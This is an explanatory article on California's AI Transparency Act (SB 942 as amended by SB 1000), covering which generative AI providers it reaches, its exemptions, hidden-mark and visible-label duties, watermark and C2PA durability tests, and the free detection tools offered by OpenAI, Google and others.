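# What California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires of generative AI providers

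## The law, its amendments and the providers it covers

The California AI Transparency Act is a state law about generative AI, software that learns patterns from existing material and produces new text, pictures, video or sound. The Act requires the makers of these systems to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in the images, video and audio that the systems produce for the public in California, and to offer a free tool that checks a file for the mark. State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat from Menlo Park, wrote the law as Senate Bill 942 (SB 942). Its duties began on 2 August 2026, and on 30 September a second Becker bill, SB 1000, rewrote many of them. The Act therefore has two versions: the 2024 text, which the Governor signed as SB 942, and the current text, as amended by SB 1000.

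Becker argued for the bill as a response to deception. In his statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 942* (2024), an analysis for an April 2024 hearing, he cited deepfake pornography and fabricated political messages. He argued that companies should label generated content as it became nearly impossible to tell from real content. In KQED's *California Leads US With New AI Transparency Law*, he gave similar examples and added scams.

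*SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, gives examples of harm from fake images and video. In February 2024, fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students circulated at a California middle school. A multinational company's Hong Kong office lost $25.6 million after fraudsters staged a video call in which everyone except the victim was fake. A hidden mark can help someone find out where a saved picture came from, but it does much less for an employee on a live call, who has no file to check. Becker conceded in 2024 that watermarks would not stop every abuse and claimed only "a measure of protection against harm".

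### Provenance, metadata and watermarks

The Act relies on provenance data, information about where digital content came from and how it has changed since. One way to carry this data is metadata, a set of descriptions attached to the file. A photograph's metadata might include the camera, the time and the place. A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, in the pixels or the sound. Watermarks can be visible, like a logo, or imperceptible.

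The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that ordinary screenshot tools, compression software and image editors can strip watermarks. People can also forge them by running a genuine photograph through a generator that adds the mark and changes nothing else. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and other companies set up the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write a common standard for attaching cryptographically signed provenance records to files.

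The 2024 text defined provenance data as any data embedded in content, or held in its metadata, to verify the content's authenticity, origin or history. The current text also requires the data to comply with, or work with, widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Data in a proprietary format that works with none of these specifications no longer counts.

### How the law reached its present form

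Becker introduced SB 942 on 17 January 2024. According to CalMatters' record of the bill, *SB 942* (2024), it initially stated only an intent that consumers should be able to tell easily whether generative AI had created images, audio, video or text. The 20 March draft added requirements for a detection tool that covered text as well as pictures and sound, a compulsory visible label, and a public registry of providers at the state's Department of Technology.

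Drafters removed the registry from the bill in May. In June they made the visible label optional and removed the word "text" from the description of the detection tool. The description still included the broader phrase "other digital content" until August, when they removed that too, leaving only image, video and audio.

Industry had pressed for the change on text. TechNet, a technology trade group writing for a coalition, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that no program could watermark text, so nobody could comply. It also argued that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every available watermarking method and had planted false marks in images. It asked for a technical-feasibility standard, which the 2024 text includes in several places. The California Chamber of Commerce, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association also opposed the bill, partly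 because they preferred federal standards.

The advocacy group Oakland Privacy raised a different objection in April 2024. It supported labels but not the detection tool, because existing detectors were so poor that one had rated sections of the United States Constitution as probably machine-written. That criticism is fair for programs that guess from writing style but has little force against a tool that looks for a provider's own marks in pictures and sound. Oakland Privacy later supported the bill, as did Transparency Coalition.ai and Protection of the Educational Rights of Kids, a children's education group.

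The Senate passed SB 942 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, and the Assembly passed it by 73 to 0 on 28 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 35 to 2 the next day, and the Governor signed the bill on 19 September. Its requirements were to take effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote and the Governor signed on 13 October 2025, delayed the act's start to 2 August 2026. The transparency duties of the European Union's AI Act, including its rules on marking and detecting AI-generated content, began the same day. The Office of Senator Josh Becker's press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), gives the date as a day earlier than the statute does. It also quotes the three academics who chaired the European working group on marking and detection. They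 described the two sets of rules as aligned and said the Californian law had helped them negotiate the European code of practice. The senator's office had reason to publish praise for the law, but the chairs were in a position to know whether it had helped.

Becker introduced SB 1000 on 9 February 2026 to fix the Act before it took effect. One of his reasons was a mismatch with AB 853, which requires large platforms to read provenance data only when the data follow widely adopted standards. A provider could mark its content in some other way, and no platform would pass the information on. The 2024 text of SB 942 already called for marks "consistent with widely accepted industry standards", although Becker's statement claimed that it did not. However, the text did not require marks to be interoperable with those standards, or define provenance data in terms of formats that platforms must read.

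SB 1000, which amended the act, passed the Senate 33 to 1 on 19 May, the Assembly 72 to 0 on 25 August and a final Senate vote 40 to 0 on 27 August (CalMatters, 2026). The Governor signed it on 30 September, and it took effect at once because it was an urgency statute. The duties in the 2024 text were therefore in force for 59 days.

Nobody registered opposition to SB 1000. The Transparency Coalition.ai, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the company ForensicVB supported it. TechNet, which had opposed SB 942, said in June that it would support the bill if it was amended further, and CalMatters now lists TechNet as a supporter. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) also supported the bill, though it objected to losing the visible label.

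Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm alert published the day after the signing, warned companies that had prepared for the old rules to revisit many of their measures. In the comparison of duties below, a licensee is a business or person to whom a provider licenses its system.

| Duty of a covered provider | 2024 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
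| Put a hidden mark (latent disclosure) in images, video and audio | Yes | Yes |
| Offer users a visible label (manifest disclosure) | Yes | No |
| Make a free detection tool available | Yes | Yes |
| Limit the personal data it takes through the tool | Yes | Yes, with broader limits |
| Limit the personal data it demands for access to the AI system | No | Yes |
| Bind licensees by contract to keep the hidden mark | Yes | No, but it must notify them of their duties |
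| Act when it knows a licensee has broken the marking function | Yes, by revoking the licence | Yes, by ending authorisation or giving notice |
| Report a licensee that does not put things right | No | Yes |
| Refrain from passing a system off as assistive technology | No | Yes |

### Who is a covered provider

All of these duties fall on a "covered provider". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) defines this as a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible within California and has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. The current text removes the 1,000,000 threshold and keeps the other two conditions.

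Both versions define a generative AI system, or "GenAI system", in the same words. It is any AI that can produce "derived synthetic content", such as text, images, video and audio, that "emulates the structure and characteristics" of its training data.

A text-only chatbot meets that definition, which includes text, but its provider has almost no duties under either version. The marking duty covers only image, video and audio content. The detection tool has to assess only those media, so a tool for a text-only system would have nothing to detect. Both requirements take practical effect once the chatbot can generate images or read its answers aloud in a synthetic voice. Regardless of medium, the current text also prohibits a provider from making access to its GenAI system depend on personal information beyond what compliance with the Act strictly requires. Read literally, this bars the provider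 of a text-only chatbot from requiring an email address at sign-up, though the drafters probably did not intend the rule to reach that far.

Deleting the threshold extended the Act to small services. For example, the maker of an image generator with 50,000 monthly users had no obligations under the Act before 30 September 2026. From that date it had the same obligations as the largest companies, with no grace period.

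Becker justified deleting the threshold by arguing that provenance standards are cheap to implement compared with developing a model. Senate staff gave another reason, reproduced by CalMatters, which is that without a threshold the duties also fall on people who download an open-source system and modify it. The cost argument is a good one for a company that has spent millions on training, but it is weaker for someone who adapts a free model over a weekend and whose development costs may be close to nothing. The definition covers any "person" who produces a publicly accessible system, whereas the March 2024 draft covered only a "business".

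The threshold was also hard to apply while it lasted. The 2024 text did not specify where the users had to be. The phrase about California's boundaries goes with "publicly accessible", not with the user count, so the more natural reading is that a service with 1.5 million users worldwide was covered even if only a few thousand were in California. A provider could still have argued that only Californians should count under a Californian consumer law. It was also unclear whether a service was covered if it passed a million users in one busy month and then fell back. The March 2024 draft had used an average over the preceding 12 months, but the enacted version dropped those words. The current text no longer has a user threshold, so a system with a handful of Californian users is covered if it is open to the public there.

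Neither version of the law defines "publicly accessible". The term presumably excludes a generator that a company runs on its own network for its own staff, but it is less clear whether it covers a system sold only to businesses. In June 2026, TechNet asked for an express exemption for business-to-business uses, arguing that providers neither know nor control what their customers generate. The current text contains no such exemption, so to fall outside the law, the seller of a business product has to argue that a service open to any paying company is not open to the public.

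### The exemptions

The 2024 text exempted websites, apps and other products and services if they offered "exclusively non-user-generated" video games, television, streaming, films or "interactive experiences". The Assembly's floor analysis in CalMatters describes this as protecting harmless uses in tightly constrained settings, such as creating user avatars in a game that otherwise uses no generative AI. The example fits the wording poorly, because an avatar that a player designs with an AI tool looks like user-generated content, and the exemption covered only services that offered none.

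SB 1000 narrowed the exemption. An early draft would have limited it to video games that could not produce highly realistic images. Becker withdrew that change after talks with the games industry, and the June draft left the 2024 exemption unchanged. The August amendments then limited it to products that provide exclusively non-user-generated video games, removing television, streaming, film and "interactive experiences", a phrase that CITED had criticised as vague.

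The change may have only a modest effect on film studios. A studio that uses an in-house generator to make scenes for its own film is not a covered provider, because the generator is not open to the public. A streaming service that lets viewers generate their own clips would probably not have qualified for the old exemption, because of the words "exclusively non-user-generated." The change matters most for services between those two, such as an interactive drama whose own system generates scenes as the viewer watches.

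Until 1 January 2029, the current text also exempts any GenAI system "designed to primarily function as assistive technology", meaning equipment or products that maintain or improve the functional capabilities of people with disabilities. Disability Rights California had raised the issue in a letter of 9 June 2026. Some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or cerebral palsy use AI voice tools in place of natural speech. The group argued that marking this speech as AI-generated would misdescribe words a person had composed and might disclose the speaker's disability.

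It asked for an exemption for audio-based tools. Becker feared that a permanent exemption would give bad actors a way around the law, and the final bill postpones the duties instead. From 2029 these systems must mark their output like other systems, and every provider's mark must state whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology. That disclosure addresses the worry about misdescribed speech reasonably well, but it doesn't address the worry about privacy and arguably makes it worse, because anyone who reads the mark will learn that the speaker probably has a disability.

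Eligibility for the exemption depends on a system's design, so a dedicated speech aid qualifies regardless of who uses it. A general-purpose voice generator does not qualify, even when a person with ALS uses it to speak. A provider that falsely claims the exemption faces a separate penalty, much larger than the Act's ordinary one.

### Platforms, hosting sites and cameras

AB 853 extends the Act beyond the makers of AI systems. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms and stand-alone search engines with more than 2,000,000 unique monthly users must detect standards-compliant provenance data in the content they distribute. They must show users whether such data exist and which AI system or device produced the content, let users inspect the details, and not knowingly remove the data. Stephen Sharp Queener, a Starling Lab researcher quoted by KQED, expects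 these platform rules to have a larger effect than the duties on AI companies, if the state enforces them. From the same date, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly make available a system that does not place the required marks. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must ensure that their new devices embed a hidden mark by default and let users include the manufacturer's name, the device and the time of recording, to the extent that this is technically feasible and compatible with widely adopted specifications. This duty covers devices produced for sale in California, wherever they are made, although KQED describes it as covering devices produced in the state.

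## Hidden marks and visible labels in generated content

The 2024 text required a provider to put a hidden mark (the "latent disclosure") in the content its system generated, whether or not the user wanted it. The provider also had to offer a visible label (the "manifest disclosure"), which the user could decline. The duty to offer the label lasted from 2 August to 30 September 2026, when the current text repealed it. The current text still requires the hidden mark but drops the 2024 definition of "latent" ("present but not manifest"). Dropping the definition probably makes no difference because the word's ordinary meaning is so close.

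### What the hidden mark must convey

Under the 2024 text, the mark had to give the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date when the system created or altered the content, and a unique identifier. The current text keeps these items but changes "version number" to "version information". It also requires the mark to convey whether the system created or altered the content and, from 1 January 2029, whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology. Both versions let the mark carry the information itself or link to a permanent website that holds it. Becker compared the result to a "nutrition list" of the content's ingredients, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*.

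The requirement to convey "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content" is ambiguous. It could mean confirming that AI was involved, or specifying whether the system created the content or altered it. An earlier draft in CalMatters' record of the bill gives some support to the first reading, since its wording was whether the content "is generated or modified by artificial intelligence". But that reading makes the item nearly pointless, because the mark only goes into content that the system created or altered. The second reading is also more useful to a viewer, who may want to know if a picture of a flood is invented or is a real photograph with a car removed. A careful provider would record which one applies.

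The 2024 text required the hidden mark to be detectable by the provider's detection tool, consistent with "widely accepted industry standards", and "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". The current text requires it to be compatible with the tool, compliant or interoperable with "widely recognized industry standards", and extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with. Neither version names a standard, and TechInformed pointed out in August 2026 that the law doesn't name C2PA.

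### What the feasibility conditions excuse

The two versions attach different conditions to these requirements.

| Part of the latent disclosure duty | Condition in the 2024 text | Condition in the current text |
|---|---|---|
| Including a mark at all | None | Technically feasible |
| Conveying the listed information | Technically feasible and reasonable | Technically feasible |
| Being permanent or very hard to remove | Technically feasible | Technically feasible |
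| Working with the provider's detection tool | None | Technically feasible |
| Fitting industry standards | None | Technically feasible |

The word "reasonable" in the 2024 text let providers omit information for non-technical reasons. A company that could embed its exact version number could have left it out and argued that including it cost too much or exposed details of an unreleased model. The current text allows only technical excuses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the change as a clarification that the requirements apply only where they are technically feasible. That description is accurate but incomplete, because the change also made the duty to convey information stricter.

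In other respects the current text is more lenient. Suppose a voice generator produces a half-second sound. The 2024 text required the provider to include a mark that its tool could detect, with no exception for short clips. Under the current text, the provider can argue that no watermark will hold in a clip that short. OpenAI, for example, warns that its checker may miss the watermark in an audio clip that is too short. The argument may not excuse the provider completely, because the duty applies "to the extent" that it is feasible, and a sound file can usually carry metadata even when it is too short for a watermark.

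Neither version defines "technically feasible", which could mean feasible for a large company with a research department or for one person adapting an open-source model. The phrase more naturally refers to the state of the technology than to a provider's budget, and the deletion of "reasonable" supports that reading.

Feasibility can also change quickly. Text watermarking is an example, although the California Act does not require it. In 2024 TechNet told legislators that no program could watermark text. In October 2026 OpenAI extended its watermarking to ChatGPT's text in the European Union, where the law requires it, though the text watermark is still weak. At a 1% false-alarm rate and before any strengthening, OpenAI's detector caught from 42.2% of passages in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish.

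### Complying with metadata and watermarks

OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata to its image files and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, in the pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that each method makes up for the other's weakness.

The software that generates an image ties a signed C2PA record to that file. Checking software can detect later changes to the record or to the parts of the file that the signature covers. The legal-technology company HaystackID calls the design "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof" because the signature exposes tampering but does not prevent it. The signature also does not show that a picture is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA specifications, argues that their promoters have sometimes encouraged more trust than the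 technology warrants.

C2PA metadata fits most of the Act's criteria well. It can hold all the required information and follows a published industry standard. However, it is hard to call it "extraordinarily difficult to remove" because a screenshot copies the picture into a new file without the signed record.

SynthID's watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot, but it carries little information. According to OpenAI, detecting the watermark indicates that an OpenAI tool probably processed the image, but not how much of the image the tool generated or edited. Someone who checks a screenshot of a ChatGPT image may therefore learn the provider's name but little of the other information the Act lists.

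A watermark is more useful if it carries a key to a full record stored elsewhere. Under C2PA, software reads the key from the pixels, looks it up in an online repository and retrieves the lost record (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, 2026). C2PA's list of methods for retrieving records had 53 entries in September 2026, including 44 watermarks. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also recommends using a watermark to reconnect a picture with its record. This arrangement probably fits the statute best, because both versions allow the mark to convey its information through a link. OpenAI's description of its marks does not mention such a link.

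OpenAI lists a SynthID watermark for its audio but no C2PA metadata, so it is unclear where software would find the system's version or the time of creation. OpenAI also does not mark content that developers generate through its API using models it will soon retire, such as gpt-image-1, but neither version of the Act exempts old models.

Other companies rely on metadata. Adobe's *C2PA metadata in AI Assistant* says Adobe uses C2PA metadata to meet AI transparency laws. It calls the metadata "durable", although a screenshot removes it.

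Two kinds of mark on the same file can contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) gives the example of a watermarked AI image with a signed record describing it as human-edited. A public C2PA viewer displayed the record and did not check for the watermark. A picture that passes through several AI tools may also be marked repeatedly, because the current text requires every covered provider whose system alters a picture to mark it, unless the edit is minor. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that detection errors increase if a file is watermarked too many times.

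### How well the marks survive

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested what social media platforms do to these marks. On 21 September 2026, while the 2024 text was in force, they used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and downloaded the posts where the platforms allowed it. They looked for marks by inspecting the metadata and by using a C2PA viewer, OpenAI's checker and Google's checker.

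Before the upload, 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks. Afterwards, most of the marks were gone, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's checkers could read, which were presumably SynthID watermarks. In an earlier test, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post uploaded one OpenAI video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms, and none of them kept the metadata.

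The two files in which the four checks found no machine-readable mark even before the upload came from Luma and had a visible watermark. The checks could have missed a proprietary mark, so this does not prove that Luma broke the law. Meta, for example, embeds its own invisible watermark, Content Seal, in pictures from its Muse Image model, and none of the four checks was designed to read it.

Watermarks last longer than metadata, but how much longer varies widely between tests. Google DeepMind's *SynthID-Image* (2025) reports a detection rate of 99.59% across a range of image edits, against 79% to 91% for the alternatives. Those are the developer's figures for its own product. According to a press release from AI or Not, which sells a rival detector, Reuters generated 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image in a July 2026 test, and Meta's checker recognised all the originals but only 45% of them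 after cropping. Meta replied that its checker was a preview.

Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a private company, tested only openly available methods, which excluded SynthID. They put watermarked images, sound and video through 32 routine changes, including compression, resizing and cropping. They also tried fingerprinting, which compares a file with a database of known files. When they tested both approaches on the same altered image copies, at least one approach traced 69% of them.

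Their study also makes it harder for a small provider to claim that watermarking is infeasible, since it shows that open watermarks exist and partly work. Providers still need to choose one carefully, because the error-correcting detectors for TrustMark, an open image watermark, reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. A provider that relied on such a detector without checking for its own expected code would wrongly tell some photographers that its AI made their pictures.

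No mark in these tests was literally permanent, so the durability requirement in either version depends heavily on its feasibility condition. A provider that uses only metadata would struggle to argue that nothing more durable is feasible, because its competitors already use watermarks that survive screenshots.

### Midjourney

Output from Midjourney, a popular image generator, appeared to have no hidden mark when the Act's duties began, according to reports collected in HaystackID's August 2026 article. Tech Times could identify neither C2PA data nor a pixel watermark in Midjourney's output on 2 August, and two trackers of provenance technology had found the same gap earlier in the year. Outsiders can look only for marks they know how to read, and HaystackID cautioned that the reports did not establish a violation.

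According to its undated help page *Content Authenticity*, Midjourney now hides a small ID tag in the file of every image it delivers. Its free checker looks for the tag and confirms that it points to a real Midjourney image, so a faked or copied tag fails.

The tag may satisfy the requirement for a unique identifier, and it could convey the other details if it links to a permanent page that lists them. However, Midjourney concedes that the tag is "easily" lost, and both versions of the Act require a mark that is extraordinarily difficult to remove if that is technically feasible. It is also unclear whether the tag works with a recognised industry standard, as the current text requires. Midjourney has answered the complaint that it had no mark at all, but the tag, as the company describes it, looks insufficient under either version.

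### Edits that trigger the duty

The current text requires a mark in content that a system "created or altered, except by minor modification". It defines a minor modification as any of the following:

- a change to brightness, contrast or colour
- sharpening
- saturating
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- file format conversion
- denoising and removal of background noise in audio

The list is closed, so any edit not on it triggers the duty, even one as trivial as removing a speck of dust from a photograph. Yet some of the listed edits can change what a picture appears to show. An AI tool that turns a protester's white flag red has made "a change to colour", and one that enlarges a blurry face and invents the missing detail has arguably only done "scaling". CITED asked for more precise descriptions of the techniques in April 2026, and these cases suggest that it was right to. The only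 later changes to the list were the removal of "resampling" and the addition of "file" to two entries.

According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 treat cropping, colour adjustment and rescaling as standard edits, but not alterations that change the meaning or substance of the content, such as replacing an object. The red flag would probably count as manipulated content in Europe. California's list is easier for a programmer to apply but also easier to exploit.

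An example shows how the two versions of the Act differ. A user uploads their own photograph to a covered provider's AI editor, has it cropped, and later asks for a new background.

Under the 2024 text, the provider did not have to include a latent disclosure in the cropped photograph, because that duty covered only AI-generated content "created by" the system. But the manifest disclosure applied to content "created or altered" by the system, so the provider had to offer the user a label that would have falsely identified the photograph as AI-generated.

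The new background was harder to classify under the California Legislature's 2024 text. The provider could argue that its system had altered an existing photograph rather than created one, and the text supports this by using "created" in one duty and "created or altered" in the other. But the required information included the name of the system that "created or altered" the content, and the licensing rules referred to disclosures in content that a system "creates or alters". A picture with a wholly generated background is also partly AI-generated in the ordinary sense. The better reading is that the picture needed a mark, but the wording left room for doubt.

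Under the current text, the provider doesn't have to mark the cropped photograph, because cropping is on the list of minor modifications. This is true whatever the crop's effect, even if the user cuts out a person to make a politician look alone. Replacing a background is not on the list, so the provider has to mark the result. On the more useful reading of the new requirement, the mark should record that the system altered the picture.

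### Why the visible label went

The manifest disclosure had to identify content as AI-generated in a way that was clear, conspicuous, suited to the medium and understandable to a reasonable person. It also had to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The Legislature repealed the disclosure requirement for three reasons.

Visible labels are easy to fake, and the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) reported concerns that this would confuse users. ForensicVB told the committee that offenders had reportedly labelled real images of child abuse as AI-generated in the hope that investigators would look elsewhere. This is a good reason for investigators not to trust labels, but a weaker reason for repeal, because offenders can add false labels whether or not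 providers offer genuine ones.

The Legislature also found that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. If a picture's label and metadata disagree, a viewer has no obvious way to decide between them. Removing the label eliminates that conflict, but a watermark and a signed record can still contradict each other.

Becker warned that labels create a binary signal, leading people to assume that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect.

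CITED argued that visible labels were the most accessible way for consumers to see quickly where content came from. It said this benefit usually outweighed the risk of misleading people, and noted that Washington State's legislature had adopted a similar law that included visible labels. A hidden mark helps only people who are suspicious enough of a picture to check it, or whose platform checks it for them.

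Experiments on labels support both sides. A research review by Rijsbosch and colleagues cites several studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content and helped counter misinformation. Other studies found that labels can reduce belief in true claims made with AI content and increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. The last finding is very close to Becker's warning.

The repeal probably did the public little harm, because the label was optional and someone who meant to deceive would have declined it. Honest users can still write a caption, and all four platforms in the Rijsbosch study let people label their own posts. But Becker's argument also counts against the rest of the Act. From 2027, large platforms must show users what the hidden marks reveal, and viewers may then assume that a post with no notice is real. In the September 2026 test, the platforms automatically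 labelled only 36 of 59 uploads of AI-generated content.

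## The free public detection tool

People need a tool to read hidden marks, so both versions of the Act require each covered provider to offer one free to the public. The tool must let a user assess whether that provider's own system created or altered an image, a video or an audio file. The 2024 text calls it an "AI detection tool" and the current text calls it a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool only has to find one provider's marks, not recognise AI content in general.

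A general detector looks for signs of AI generation in the content itself. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, for example, analyses statistical traces that often appear in AI-generated video, scores each frame and estimates the probability that the whole video is synthetic. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, had mixed results with a demonstration version. Such a detector can flag video from any system, but it gives only an estimate. The tool the Act requires can provide much firmer evidence when it finds a mark, but little information when it finds none.

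### Why a negative result proves little

If OpenAI's checker finds no mark in a picture of a burning building, the picture may be a real photograph. It may also come from another company's generator or an old OpenAI model, or it may have lost its marks in a screenshot. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, advises treating a negative result as "an absence of detected evidence". Trying other companies' checkers helps, but nobody can try them all, since the Act's current text covers every image generator open to the Californian public. A deceiver can also choose a generator whose maker ignores the law.

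A provider's own editing software can also cause a false negative. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people capture and preserve video evidence, told Becker that cropping or re-encoding a file breaks its signed C2PA record. It asked for a rule requiring a system that makes such a minor modification to add a new record linked to the old one, but the final bill did not include it.

### The criteria

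| | 2024 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can assess | Whether the provider's system created or altered the content | The same, except for minor modifications |
| Price | Free | Free |
| Access | Public, with reasonable limits for security | Public, with reasonable limits for security or against malicious misuse |
| Input | An upload or a link | An upload or a link |
| Output | Any system provenance data the tool detects, but no personal provenance data | Any system provenance data the tool detects, but no personal information without express consent |
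| Use away from the provider's website | Through an application programming interface (API) | Through "technology, including" an API |
| Another organisation's tool | No express provision | Allowed on three conditions |

System provenance data is information that cannot reasonably be tied to a particular user and that concerns either the content's authenticity or the device, system or service used to generate it. An API lets one program send requests directly to another, so a newsroom could run the detection tool from its own software.

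Under the 2024 text, the provider's tool had to let users find out that an AI editor had cropped a photograph, but a photograph that had only been cropped did not need a hidden mark. The current text excludes minor modifications, such as cropping, so the marking duty and the tool now cover the same edits.

### Limits on access and the use of feedback

Both the 2024 text and the current text let a provider restrict access to the tool to address "demonstrable risks to the security or integrity" of its AI system. The current text also allows limits that prevent malicious misuse of the tool. For example, someone could use the tool to help remove a watermark by altering a picture slightly, checking it and repeating until the tool finds nothing. Under the 2024 text, a provider had to argue that this endangered its AI system and not just its watermark.

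OpenAI prohibits this use of its checker and sets strict rate limits on its API. It considers requests for higher limits from newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators, but not for general business uses such as commercial fraud prevention. A bank that wants to check thousands of customers' photographs is not acting maliciously, so the new wording does not obviously justify refusing it a higher limit. OpenAI could reply that the bank still has the default limits and that heavy traffic is a risk whoever sends it. That seems reasonable as long as the default limits are enough for ordinary use.

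A provider must also collect users' feedback on how well its tool works and incorporate relevant feedback "into any attempt to improve" it. Neither version requires the provider to try to improve the tool, so on a literal reading, it could collect complaints and leave a poor tool unchanged if the tool met the other criteria.

### Privacy

Provenance data can include personal details, such as a photographer's name. The 2024 text barred the tool from showing "personal provenance data", which covered personal information and any unique device, system or service information that could reasonably be tied to a particular user. It also put three limits on what the provider could take or keep:

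- It could not collect or retain personal information from the tool's users, except the contact details of people who sent feedback and opted in to being contacted. It could use those details only to evaluate and improve the tool.
- It could not keep submitted content for longer than it needed to comply with the rules on the tool.
- It could not retain any personal provenance data from that content.

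The current text, as CalMatters reproduces it, lets the tool show a user's personal information if that user has expressly consented to including it in the content. The provider must first tell the user what the tool may show and warn that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee gave attribution as a reason for allowing this. For example, an illustrator who uses an AI editor may want her name to appear when someone checks her picture, though her consent would not cover the name of the person she drew.

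The current text also replaces the three limits with a general one. A provider may not collect, use, retain, sell or share personal information from the tool's users, or from the content they submit, beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act. It may still use personal information to communicate with people who opt in.

Morrison Foerster describes the new restrictions as broader. They are broader on selling and sharing, but the old rules were stricter in two ways. They banned almost all collection of users' personal information, with no exception for what the provider needed to run the tool. They also limited how long a provider could keep any submission, whether or not it contained personal information. The current text has no separate limit on keeping content, so a provider could apparently keep a submission with no personal information, such as a picture of an empty beach,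 indefinitely.

In June 2026, TechNet told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill restricted the operational data companies needed to maintain and improve their tools, and relied too heavily on user feedback.

### A check with OpenAI's tool

OpenAI previewed a web checker for images on 19 May 2026. It added audio and an API on 31 July, two days before the Act's duties began. Users upload a single image, audio file or PDF to the web page, which reports whether it found C2PA metadata, a SynthID watermark or neither. The Act does not require checks on PDFs.

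The API returns a more detailed result. A developer's program sends one file per request and receives the result in the response. The result for an image has separate entries for the C2PA metadata and the watermark, while the result for audio has only a watermark entry.

| Entry | What comes back |
|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | "Detected" or "not detected"; whether the record is trusted, valid, invalid or absent; and, where available, who issued it, which model generated the image and when |
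| SynthID watermark | "Detected" or "not detected"; and, where available, the model and time |

The metadata entry is "detected" only if the record is trusted or valid, names OpenAI as its issuer and includes an AI-generation action. An image with another company's record is therefore marked "not detected", although the entry may still name that company. The metadata and watermark entries can also differ. In OpenAI's sample result, an image has a trusted OpenAI record dated 27 July 2026, but the watermark check found nothing. Someone who looked only at the watermark entry would miss the evidence that OpenAI's system generated the image.

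The developer guide lists PNG, JPEG and WebP images and six audio formats, including MP3 and WAV. Files can be up to 50 MiB, and audio can be up to 60 seconds long. OpenAI has since added PDFs to the API.

Three features of the tool fit the Act less well. First, OpenAI's web page accepts uploads but has no box for a link. The statute requires a tool that "allows a user to upload content or provide" a link. OpenAI can argue that either is enough, but a rule that allows a user to do one thing or another usually leaves the choice to the user. On that reading, the web page falls short of both versions.

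The tool also does not check video. OpenAI's help page says Sora, its video generator, is discontinued, but lists sora-2 among the API models the company plans to retire soon. If developers can still generate video with that model, the Act requires a way to check that video. EBU Spotlight reports that journalists and researchers have tried checking screenshots from videos instead.

Finally, the sample result has no field for whether the system created or altered the image. The current text requires the hidden mark to convey this, and the tool must report any system provenance data it detects. The guide dates from August, before that requirement existed, so OpenAI may need to add the field.

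### Whether a tool that needs a key is public

A program needs a key from an OpenAI account to use the API. Checks are free within the usage limits, but it is less clear whether the API is public. In OpenAI's favour, the Act requires the tool as a whole to be publicly accessible, and anyone can use the web page. A key also helps OpenAI enforce its limits, for example by cutting off someone who is testing ways to remove a watermark. However, both versions of the Act require an API that lets "a user" invoke the tool, which suggests any member of the public and not just approved developers, and the guide warns that an organisation without access will receive an error.

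The personal information an account requires is a bigger problem than the key. Under the 2024 text, a provider could not collect personal information from the tool's users unless they opted in when giving feedback. An account that requires a name or an email address is hard to reconcile with that rule.

Under the current text, a provider may require personal information for access only if the information is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. The March 2026 draft would have let providers collect what was reasonably necessary for "user authentication", but the Legislature dropped those words. The Act permits limits on access but does not require them, so knowing who users are is not obviously necessary for compliance, though a provider can still argue that it needs this information to enforce its limits. A provider could avoid the problem by issuing keys that anyone can get without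 giving a name or email address.

### Google's, Meta's and TikTok's checkers

Google first built its checks into the Gemini app and later into Chrome and Search. Its separate website, SynthID Detector, was open only to selected testers until October 2026, when Google made it available to everyone (Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The website accepts 20 image, video and audio formats, and it shows which segments of a video or audio file carry a watermark.

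Google sets daily limits on its SynthID Detector and bans bulk checks by software, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). It deletes uploads after returning the results but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours. The Act's current text restricts keeping the signature only if it counts as personal information, in which case Google would have to show that keeping it was strictly necessary.

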